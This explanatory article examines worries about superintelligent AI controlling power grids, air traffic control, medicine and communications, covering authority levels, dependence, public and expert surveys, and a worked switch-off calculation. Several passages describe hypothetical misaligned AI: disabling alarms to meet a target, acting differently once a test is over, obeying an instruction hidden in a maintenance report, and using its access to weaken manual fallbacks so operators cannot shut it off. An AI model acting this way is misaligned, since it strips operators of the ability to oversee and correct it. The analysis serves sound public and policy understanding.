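# Worry about putting superintelligent AI in charge of critical infrastructure

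## What critical infrastructure, superintelligent AI and dependence mean

A few operators in an electricity grid's control room keep the power flowing into the network equal to the power that homes and factories draw from it. They have to do this constantly because the wires store almost no energy and a large mismatch can black out a region. Much of the work is prediction. On a winter afternoon, the operators use software trained on years of demand and weather data to estimate how much electricity people will use at six o'clock, then decide which power stations to start. This software is a modest form of artificial intelligence (AI). If it stopped working, the operators would go back to last week's figures and their own judgement, and the grid would be more expensive to run and have a smaller safety margin.

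Many people, including experts, fear what would happen if a far more capable AI took charge of that room and its counterparts in air traffic control, medicine and communications, and the staff then lost the means to take the work back. As far as is publicly known, no superintelligent AI runs a critical system today. The fear is about a future system, but nearly all the relevant evidence comes from present AI.

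### Which systems are critical

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's safety, health or economy. The US Congress put a similar definition into law in 2001, and *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, still uses it as a starting point. The legal definition covers vital systems and assets "whether physical or virtual", so software can qualify as well as dams.

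Governments sort these systems into sectors, and the United States has sixteen. In *Transportation Systems Sector*, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA puts air traffic control under aviation, one of seven branches of transportation, together with aircraft and about 19,700 airports, heliports and landing strips. Medicine belongs to the healthcare and public health sector. Communications is also a sector, and the emergency agency FEMA, in *Critical Infrastructure Sector Descriptions*, describes it as underlying the operations of all businesses, public safety organisations and government.

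The European Union has a similar list. Its Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 covers eleven sectors, among them energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, which includes communications networks. The directive's annex lists air traffic control operators under transport. Lawmakers gave the sectors' growing interdependence as a reason for treating them together. Hospitals and telephone exchanges need electricity, and the grid's control room needs working data lines to reach its power stations.

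Within a sector, the harm an AI mistake can do depends on which computers the AI is used in. A mistake in office software may produce a wrong bill, while one in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and pumps, can flood a street or cut the power to it. Sheh and Stanley (2026), of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, expect critical infrastructure to rely increasingly on AI in both kinds of system. They wrote *Concept Note* to launch a guide to AI risks for infrastructure operators.

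### Narrow software, frontier models and superintelligent AI

Most of the AI in infrastructure today is narrow prediction software like the demand forecast. It takes in the temperature, the hour, the day of the week and recent consumption, and it produces only a number. Engineers can compare that number with the next day's actual demand, and after a year they know the forecast's usual error quite well. The forecast can still be badly wrong, for instance in weather unlike any in its training data.

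A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can summarise an alarm log, explain a fault to a trainee and write the code for a new display. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to other software and let it take actions over many steps. In December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and can work in large teams of agents. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Methods for aligning and monitoring these models remain imperfect.

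That range of abilities makes it harder to vouch for a frontier model than for a forecast. No single error figure covers everything an agent might do in a control room, and a good record at summarising logs is weak evidence of how well it would operate a circuit breaker.

Superintelligent AI would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the entrepreneur Guy Zidkia, who defines it similarly, as AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Frontier models beat experts at some tasks, which is not enough to qualify, but some people in the industry expect superintelligent AI soon. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI and finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of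 a vastly more capable system.

The important change for infrastructure would be in people's ability to check the system's work. Engineers who use a demand forecast know far more about the grid than the forecasting software takes into account, so they can judge its output. A superintelligent AI would understand the grid better than they do, and they couldn't reliably tell an excellent switching plan from a harmful one by reading it. They could try the plan in a simulator or watch the results, but a simulator contains only what its builders thought to put in, and some results would appear too late to undo.

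### How much authority people give the AI

A system's capability is separate from its authority to act. A grid company could limit a superintelligent AI to giving advice, while an old protective relay, which contains no AI and follows one fixed rule, opens a breaker within a fraction of a second without human approval.

Suppose a power line will overload in twenty minutes, and the fix is to lower one power station's output and raise another's. The people who run the control room could give an AI any of four degrees of authority over this change.

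| Authority | In the control room | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI advises | It recommends new output levels; the operator decides and phones the power stations | The stations carry on as before |
| 2. The AI acts after approval | It drafts the orders and sends them once the operator has approved them | The orders stay unsent |
| 3. The AI acts unless vetoed | It displays the orders and sends them after two minutes unless the operator stops it | The orders go out |
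| 4. The AI acts alone | It sends the orders, and the operator can read them afterwards in a log | The orders go out |

An AI that only gives advice provides decision support, and a human decides and acts. Under autonomous control, the AI acts without a human approving each action. Control becomes autonomous once the operator has only a veto, and the right-hand column shows why the boundary is there. If the operator is distracted, the power line stays overloaded when the AI needs approval, but the AI's choice takes effect, whatever it is, when the operator has only a veto. Neither default is always safer, because an overloaded line can start a blackout even if no AI is involved.

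An AI's formal authority can differ from its authority in practice. If an operator receives three hundred requests in a shift and has ten seconds for each, the operator formally approves every action, but the AI is close to acting alone. Some grid faults develop in less than a second, which leaves no time for a human decision. A company may also give one AI different authority for different actions, so that it can make small cuts to output by itself but needs human approval to disconnect a town.

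Sheh and Stanley foresee uses across most of this scale, from diagnostic assistants that give a traceable rationale for each recommendation to AI agents that respond autonomously to cybersecurity incidents within tested guardrails. Both are proposals for today's kind of AI.

### Dependence and what wears away the alternative

A service depends on an AI to the extent that it would get worse if somebody switched the AI off. A service can depend on an AI no matter how much authority the AI has. For example, operators who have forgotten how to estimate demand depend heavily on an AI that forecasts it, even if the AI controls no equipment.

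Dependence is limited by having a fallback, which is the staff, skills and equipment that keep a service running when the AI is off. In the control room, this means having enough operators on each shift who can balance the grid by hand, and telephone lines that work when the data network does not. A fallback that exists only in a manual may not work in practice. It can be tested by turning the AI off for a day, under supervision, and seeing how the shift copes.

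Two human tendencies erode it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without enough checking, as people understandably do after seeing many of them turn out well. Deskilling is the loss of human skill that follows when a machine does the work. Experienced staff lose their skills slowly, but new recruits may never acquire them, and a company that has hired fewer recruits to save money cannot quickly rebuild those skills.

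A common-mode failure is one fault that disables many systems at once because they share a component. If a grid company, a hospital and a telephone company all rent the same frontier model from the same supplier, one bad update could disable all three at once. The grid's operators would then be unable to follow their fallback procedure, which requires the telephone. A second copy of the model would not help, because it would contain the same fault.

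If these processes go far enough, they could lead to irreversible dependence, a state in which people can still switch an AI off but nobody will, because doing so would cause too much harm.

### Failure, attack and misalignment

An AI can contribute to a town losing its electricity in three quite different ways, which public arguments about AI often fail to distinguish.

The AI may fail by doing its job badly. For example, during an ice storm unlike anything in its training data, it may forecast far too little demand for electricity, leaving operators with too few power stations running. Nobody intended harm, and the software was doing the job it was designed for. Engineers have long experience with such failures. They test equipment under unusual conditions, keep spare capacity and write down what to do when an instrument gives a wrong reading.

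Someone may also attack or misuse the AI. An intruder could steal an operator's password and order an AI agent to open breakers. An intruder could also hide an instruction in a maintenance report, which the agent reads as part of its work and then follows. An employee with authorized access could do as much damage. The weak point in these cases is access, and a more capable AI makes them worse because the attacker can use whatever the AI can do.

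An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. An agent told to reduce the number of overload alarms, for example, might disable the alarms. In the scenario that worries people most, a future AI with its own aims treats the operators' ability to switch it off as an obstacle and arranges the grid so that they cannot run it without the AI.

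The remedies for failure and attack do not carry over well to an AI with aims of its own. Testing is good at finding ordinary failures, but an AI that can recognise a test may behave differently once it is over. Strong passwords keep intruders out but do not restrain an AI that operators have deliberately given access. Sheh and Stanley's examples include plant monitoring that developers have hardened against hostile input, which addresses attack, and that staff watch for conditions outside its verified range, which addresses failure. None of their examples is directly about an AI with its own aims, though guardrails on agents would be somewhat relevant.

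A superintelligent AI should make fewer plain mistakes than today's software, so people who worry mainly about failure can reasonably see it as the safer operator. People who worry about misuse or misalignment expect it to be more dangerous, because a competent system in the wrong hands, or with the wrong aims, can do more harm than a less competent one. Much of the disagreement about AI in infrastructure is between people who are worried about different dangers.

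### What "SI" means in US government documents

Official American documents now use almost the same word for something much broader. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), requires federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". Croxton (2026) had explained in *'Super Intelligence'* a few days earlier that the phrase already had its own meaning.

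The order uses the name "Super Intelligence" for what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Giella quotes the definition it adopts from that law: a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. This definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it covers both the demand forecast in the control room and a spam filter.

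According to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the change applies to letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory material. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term unless someone amends them, and federal law still covers the same range of technologies. This may change, as Trump gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That period ended in late November, and the White House had apparently published no draft by early December.

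For now, the results can mislead readers. NIST credits its information technology laboratory with over 40 years of expertise in "SI-related research" and lists among its goals the application of SI to cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Read literally, these statements would mean that NIST has decades of expertise in superintelligent AI and that the US government is preparing to bring it into the power grid, but they refer to AI in general. A document's date is not a reliable guide to which meaning is intended, because pages can be revised later. NIST created this web page in March 2026 and revised it the day after the order.

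Usage is also uneven. Giella found both terms side by side in material from the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so federal and Californian documents may use different names for the same product. Members of Congress mostly keep the older sense of "superintelligence". Representative Ted Lieu would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that is near or past the threshold of superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was not referring to tools such as demand forecasts when he called in December for a ban on superintelligence.

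## What surveys of the public and of experts have found

Most Americans worry about advanced AI, and most want people to stay in control of it. Their views on AI in critical infrastructure are much harder to determine, because pollsters usually ask about AI in general or in people's own lives. Nearly all the surveys below are American, and several date from September 2026, when warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news.

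### How worried the public is

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll of adults that Quinnipiac University published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Someone who thinks the chance of this is one in a hundred could reasonably be very concerned, so the poll does not show that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe.

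Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. The first danger is misuse and the second is close to misalignment, although an agent can also do harm through error. Neither answer clearly covers an AI that does its job badly.

In the same poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the people who run AI companies, 29% had not much, and 24% had some or a lot. This matters for infrastructure because few hospitals or grid companies could build their own frontier model, so they would probably rent one from these firms.

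The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, drawn from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important priority, and Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on this. However, "human control" is vague, because it covers an operator who approves each of an AI's actions and, arguably, one who only has two minutes to veto an action.

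Democrats and Republicans differ in how serious they think the risks of AI are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious in a poll for the *Economist* on 18–21 September, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

### Which decisions people would give to AI

People are much warier when asked about giving AI authority. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026, about AI's role in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved. Others would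 accept AI as an assistant, 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

The respondents were a nonprobability sample, recruited online rather than drawn at random from the population. The researchers adjusted the results for age, education, region, internet use and several other traits, but people who answer online surveys may differ from other people in ways the adjustments don't correct. They are probably more comfortable with computers than most. If so, the true opposition could be somewhat higher, and only an enormous sampling problem could turn "fewer than one in ten" into a majority.

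Using AI does not seem to remove the worry. In the Rutgers survey, 27% of respondents used AI every day, and 48% of those daily users were worried about it, compared with half of all adults.

All five of the Rutgers decisions are judgements about a particular person, so they are an uncertain guide to infrastructure, where an AI might instead choose between two power stations. CBS News and YouGov asked 2,500 adults about a wider list of tasks on 16–19 March 2026. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that people were comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring work such as proofreading. They were less comfortable with it making medical diagnoses, handling their finances or driving their taxis, where a mistake would affect them quickly. Balancing a grid is impersonal, and boring on most days, but a mistake can leave a whole region without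 heat. It is hard to guess from the CBS list which of these features would matter more to people.

An older poll suggests that many people distinguish between what AI can do and what they would allow it to do. In the poll, by the non-profit research organisation MITRE (2023) and the Harris Poll, 54% of Americans agreed that AI was advanced enough for mission-critical uses in defence and national security, but only 37% were comfortable with government agencies using AI to make decisions that directly affected them. In a separate sample of 200 people who worked in technology, the figures were 73% and 65%. These respondents were judging the AI of early 2023 or before, which was far weaker than today's.

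Answers about AI in medicine depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Morning Consult and the Stevens Institute of Technology asked Americans in February 2024 which sectors they trusted with AI, the military and health care ranked highest, according to Local News Matters. Two years later, medical diagnosis was among the tasks that made CBS's respondents uneasy. Opinion may have changed, but people can also trust hospitals more than other institutions to use AI sensibly and still want a doctor to make the diagnosis.

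### Opinions about superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on superintelligent AI, sponsored one of the more detailed surveys about AI systems that do not exist yet. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a reported margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

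In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read descriptions of two levels of AI. "Expert-level AI" would pursue complex goals by itself and match skilled humans across a wide range of tasks, including diagnosing patients and writing software for critical infrastructure. "Superhuman AI," the survey's term for superintelligent AI, would have abilities that included coordinating complex global systems, such as shipping, better than human-led institutions. Each description mentioned infrastructure in only one item of a list of six or seven.

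Bryson Gillette classed 64% of adults as "not bought in" on superhuman AI. This group included the 30% of adults who thought companies should never develop it, and those who thought companies should develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. For expert-level AI, the "not bought in" share was about 57%.

Most respondents also saw benefits. Eighty-three percent said curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 67% said solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. But 66% said the risk of superhuman AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop it, and 65% said the same about AI replacing human decision-making. That last concern is probably the closest the survey came to the worry about putting AI in charge of critical infrastructure.

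People who knew more about AI's current abilities were more worried. Among those who scored high on a quiz, 77% counted loss of control as a reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those who scored low. The link may be partly an artefact, because some quiz items were about whether AI can already deceive humans or act to prevent its own shutdown, and the correct answer was yes. A respondent who suspected the worst of AI would have got those right without knowing much about it.

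At the end of September 2026, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The difference from the 64% in the earlier survey does not mean that opposition fell, because that survey covered all adults and allowed for development after proof of safety.

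### Whom people want to decide

FLI's 2025 survey asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. For both expert-level and superhuman AI, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The technology companies developing AI came fourth, though respondents with low quiz scores put them first.

In the United States, 52% of people wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states and 33% were not sure, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 people in February and March. Neither major party is widely trusted on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on the issue and 21% the Republican Party, while 39% trusted neither. Support for independent standards is broader, with 86% in the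 Quinnipiac poll saying they would require AI companies to meet them, even if that slowed development.

Americans may have thought better of the companies a few years ago. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults, run at Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. About 42% had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 27% for the federal government. Quinnipiac's 2026 figure for company leaders was 24%, but comparing the two surveys may overstate any fall in confidence, because "technology companies" in 2018 included makers of popular phones and search engines, and people tend to like a company better than its leader.

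The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep pace with AI development.

These questions are mostly about who should govern the development of AI. Someone could want international scientists to decide whether a company may build a superintelligent AI, and still want doctors at the local hospital to decide whether to use it there.

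### What AI researchers and other experts think

Experts are generally more hopeful about AI than the public. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. It found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Pew's experts had presented or published work at AI conferences, so most had chosen to spend their careers on the technology. Even so, slightly more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

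People can be hopeful about the likely outcome of AI and still fear a rare, terrible one. In late 2023, a large survey asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The median answer of the 1,321 researchers who received this version of the question was 5%, but a minority gave far higher numbers, which pulled the average up to about 16%. The survey did not separate extinction from disempowerment. Disempowerment is closer to the worry about infrastructure, since a society that cannot manage without an AI has lost power even if everyone in it is alive and well.

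In a UK-led survey of AI researchers, only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. But Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. Respondents who thought human-level AI was inevitable were keener on fast development and more likely to see benefits than risks.

By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Slowing and stopping are very different policies, and the combined figure does not show how many researchers would support stopping. The result may well reflect growing alarm, because models improved enormously between the surveys, but the questions also differed, and wording alone can change such a figure considerably.

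Elon University in North Carolina collects expert opinion by sending open questions to people it has picked for their knowledge of technology and publishing their essays. About 300 people took part in its 2025 canvass on how AI would change human beings by 2035. Half expected changes for better and worse in roughly equal measure, 23% mostly for the worse and 16% mostly for the better. Since Elon did not draw a random sample, these percentages describe only the people who replied. The essays are more useful than the percentages because respondents explain their reasons in them.

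### How the wording changes the answer

The 5% and 3% figures conflict less than they seem to, because a person's main worry is only the first on their list. A researcher may put a 5% probability on catastrophe and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening and which they can do something about. A question about main worries might therefore miss that the researcher sees a 5% chance of destroying humanity, a risk safety engineers would regard as intolerable.

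Small changes in wording can also affect the answers. The 2023 survey asked other researchers a version of its question that specified human inability to control future advanced AI systems as the cause of the catastrophe. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general version. Logically it should have been no higher than 5%, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Naming the cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

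Critics of that survey argue that its repeated questions about extinction encourage people to treat it as a serious possibility, and that researchers who already worry about extinction are more likely to reply. The survey's designers had tried to prevent the second problem by revealing little about the content in their invitations. They also warned that answers depend on framing and that experts in AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers do not dismiss the danger, but its median of 5% should not be used in risk calculations as if it were a measured failure rate.

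FLI's survey is open to a similar objection. Before answering, respondents read that critics warn of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. But they also read that proponents expect "enormous benefits". Large majorities endorsed those benefits, which suggests that the text did not simply frighten them. Polls by less committed organisations found similar views on the need for control, so the sponsor's views can't account for the whole result, though the exact percentages deserve less confidence.

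Respondents also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. In a Bryson Gillette poll, 52% of people working in AI or machine learning said they supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in the same group, so at least some of them must have supported both.

Poll questions that force a choice between two worries can understate how many people hold each one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a Quinnipiac poll twelve days later, only a third picked autonomous agents over human misuse as the greater concern. The lower figure reflects the forced choice rather than a drop in worry, since many of those who chose misuse presumably had both worries.

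Poll results also depend on the alternatives offered. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of US voters, 78% chose mandatory safety and security standards and 14% chose no regulation. No regulation is about the weakest alternative to mandatory standards that a poll could offer, but the institute, which advocates regulation, also tested others, and respondents preferred standards each time. In 2023, support for a pause in AI research ranged from 51% to 61% depending on the framing. Such differences in wording can shift a result by ten points, but they would be unlikely to create a majority as large as 78%.

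### Questions about infrastructure itself

Polls that ask directly whether an AI should run air traffic control, electricity or communications are hard to find. *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (Rose, 2026) mentions rising public anxiety in connection with new software for American air traffic controllers, but the anxiety is about AI in general.

The closest question to this worry comes from Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, which showed each respondent five challenges chosen at random from thirteen that AI might bring. One of the thirteen was AI failures in critical infrastructure, and two others correspond roughly to attack and misalignment. Between 745 and 783 people answered each of these three. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the full wording.

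| Danger | What respondents read | At least 60% likely to affect many Americans within ten years | Very important to manage carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | AI in the military or in power grids, highways or hospital networks fails by accident, and a tenth or more of humanity might die | 37% | 53% |
| Attack | People use AI for cyberattacks, for example to shut down power grids or hospital networks | 56% | 62% |
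| Misalignment | AI unintentionally makes decisions that go against its users' values, such as physically harming people | 46% | 56% |

The first two descriptions mention power grids and hospital networks, but people thought the attack much more likely than the accident. That matches Quinnipiac's finding eight years later that more people worry about human misuse than about autonomous agents. But the description of failure is a seriously flawed measure of opinion about infrastructure because it set the death toll at "10 percent or more of all humans", which today would be around 800 million people. A respondent who expected AI to cause blackouts, and perhaps hundreds of deaths, had no obvious way to say so. The failure item also had the smallest share of "very important" answers among the thirteen, but the next lowest was only a point or two higher, well within the sampling error.

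The result is also old. The researchers explained AI by showing people examples such as spam blocking and film recommendations. None of the respondents had used a modern frontier model, and few are likely to have imagined an AI agent with access to a utility's computers.

Judging from recent polls, most Americans would probably object to an AI running a grid or a hospital without human supervision, because so few would let one decide even a loan application unsupervised. Many might accept an AI that advises air traffic controllers, since a sizeable minority accepts its help with decisions as sensitive as parole. However, Quinnipiac's 73% does not measure the share of Americans who oppose AI in the power grid. People's views on a particular system would depend on who runs it and how well it works, and experience could make those views more or less favorable.

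Public worry also doesn't show how likely the danger is. The Rutgers researchers asked respondents to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%. Daily AI users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

Surveys also leave a gap on dependence. The AI Policy Institute found that voters want companies to build the most powerful AI systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. An AI with a working off switch could meet the first condition even if people had become irreversibly dependent on it. The poll does not show how much more voters would pay in bills or taxes to keep enough staff trained to work without the AI that someone would dare to switch it off.

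## The argument that dependence on AI could become irreversible

Several groups of researchers argue that a long series of reasonable decisions could make a country irreversibly dependent on AI. Today's AI provides some evidence about the early steps in this process. The later steps are predictions, and no critical service is known to have gone through all of them.

### From a useful tool to a switch nobody uses

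In an electricity grid's control room, the argument would run like this:

1. An AI balances the grid better than the staff do, or more cheaply.
2. Competition spreads it, because companies that refuse it have higher costs than companies that use it.
3. The work becomes faster and more complicated, since an AI can handle that, until people can no longer check it.
4. The fallback decays. Experienced operators retire, and the company sees little reason to train new ones.
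5. Switching the AI off would now cause too much harm.
6. Managers and ministers keep the legal right to switch it off, but they do not use it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a short version of most of this sequence. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is the Meta executive who has warned against a "handover" to AI. In their account, AI begins with emails and paperwork and ends up managing supply chains that no human could manage, while companies need more and more AI just to keep pace with the AI already in use. The three compare this dependence to reliance on the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense costs, and they expect people to lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

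*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a wider loss, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in one role after another, without any AI seeking power. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, and that reason weakens if AI companies pay most of the tax. The paper also suggests that people's ability to do the work themselves can start to decline before AI takes it over. A student who expects AI to run the power grid in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning how to run it.

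*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the clearest account of the last step. It describes switching off a dangerous AI as a good remedy if people notice the danger in time, know which components to stop, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. Dependence removes the third condition even where the first two hold. The organisation still has the authority and physical access to switch the AI off, but it has no workable alternative to it.

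These accounts differ on how avoidable irreversible dependence is and on what would help. Hendrycks and his co-authors write as if the process mostly sustains itself once it starts. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that it is not inevitable, and that fallback systems and retained expertise can limit the disruption of switching AI off. Keeping grid operators in practice would therefore address much of their worry. It would do little to address the worry of Kulveit and colleagues, because a country with well-trained grid operators could still have a government that no longer needed its citizens.

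### When switching off is the better choice

A worked example shows how much the fallback matters. All the numbers in it are invented.

In a hypothetical case, an AI balances a region's electricity grid, and engineers find signs that it may be misaligned. To examine it, they need to turn it off for 30 days while staff run the grid by hand. If they leave it on and their suspicion is right, the AI will black out the whole region for 60 days. Harm can be counted in lost days. One lost day is a day with no electricity, or ten days in which a tenth of demand goes unmet.

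Switching the AI off for 30 days loses 3 days' worth of supply if the fallback can meet 90% of demand, and 24 days' worth if it can meet only 20%. The expected loss from leaving the AI on is 60 days' worth of supply multiplied by the probability that the suspicion is right.

| | Fallback at 90% | Fallback at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of switching off | 3 lost days | 24 lost days |
| Expected harm of leaving the AI on, at 10% suspicion | 6 lost days | 6 lost days |
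| Better choice at 10% suspicion | Off | On |
| Suspicion at which switching off becomes better | 5% | 40% |

The engineers have the same AI and the same evidence in both columns. In the right-hand column, they should leave the AI running despite a one-in-ten chance of a two-month blackout, because spending on training was cut years earlier.

In general, switching off is the better choice when

p > (1 − f) × T / D

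where p is the probability that the suspicion is right, f is the share of demand the fallback can meet, T is the number of days the AI must stay off, and D is the number of days of blackout that people fear. Dependence is irreversible in the strictest sense when the right-hand side reaches 1. That happens with the 20% fallback if the AI has to stay off for 75 days, since the shortage would then cost 60 lost days, as many as the blackout. Even engineers who were certain of the coming disaster would gain nothing by switching off. With the 90% fallback, a 75-day examination raises the threshold only to 12.5%.

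People would probably stop using the switch well before that point. Evidence about an AI's aims is seldom good enough to justify 40% confidence. An official who switches the AI off causes a certain and visible shortage, while one who leaves it on will usually see no harm follow. Switching off may also not prevent all the harm, for instance if other systems have already acted on the AI's orders. If it prevents only half, both thresholds double, from 5% and 40% to 10% and 80%.

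The company could make switching off easier by removing the AI from one district at a time or limiting it to giving advice. The threshold for switching off also falls when people fear a worse disaster. If they feared 600 lost days instead of 60, the figures would fall to 0.5% and 4%. Dependence is therefore a weaker obstacle to switching off the AI when people fear the worst catastrophes, provided that those in charge believe the warning.

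The example probably understates the value of a good fallback. A company that is 10% short of power can pause some factories and spare everyone else, while one that is 80% short may have to cut off hospitals and water pumps.

### What superintelligent AI would add

Everything described so far could happen with an AI no smarter than today's. A superintelligent AI would make the calculation harder because it could affect the numbers used in it.

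The engineers' suspicion usually comes from logs, test results and the AI's own explanations. If they cannot judge the AI's plans, they cannot estimate p sensibly, and examining the AI would take longer, which raises T. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss an AI that has improved itself very rapidly. They cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and they compare people's chances of containing such an AI to those of three-year-olds containing an adult.

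Such an AI might also influence its overseers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this. "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the experiments they criticise, the subjects risked nothing, or at most gave up a £20 bonus to charity, so the results are poor evidence that an AI could talk an engineer into something dangerous. But an AI in charge of a grid with a 20% fallback would not need to do that, because it could truthfully say that leaving it on was in nearly everybody's interest that month.

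Finally, the AI could exploit its access. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system may be technically able to do more than its owners have authorised. An AI with permission to balance the grid will usually have some way to reach the computers that record what it does, and a more capable AI would find more ways. It could use them to make the feared harm larger or the fallback weaker, for example by retiring manual controls in the name of efficiency. The AI would have to be misaligned to do this, and nobody knows how likely that is, because no such system exists.

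A well-behaved superintelligence might also help by writing better manuals than any engineer could and training operators in a fraction of the usual time, but engineers would still have to decide whether to trust the manuals.

### Will critical services adopt AI that quickly?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the early steps will be slow. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. They think it may transform society, but over decades and as a tool that people control. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, partly because AI tools make people more capable too.

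Their evidence on adoption comes largely from about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. One hospital system for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

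They do not think competition has to override this caution. Steamboat operators and meatpackers also cut corners on safety until regulators made them bear the costs. Among driverless car companies, the more careful Waymo outlasted Cruise, which lost its licence. Cruise also illustrates the switch-off calculation. People had other ways to get around, so the authorities could take its cars off the road with little disruption to the public.

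Finance has moved faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby 2026) cites a November 2024 survey by two British regulators, which found that around three-quarters of financial firms were already using AI. Most uses involved some autonomous decision-making, though only a small fraction were fully autonomous. "Using AI" can include trivial uses, and mistakes in banking are usually easier to reverse than mistakes in running a power grid. Still, the survey shows a critical sector adopting AI widely while giving it limited authority, which fits the first two steps of the argument but does not settle the others.

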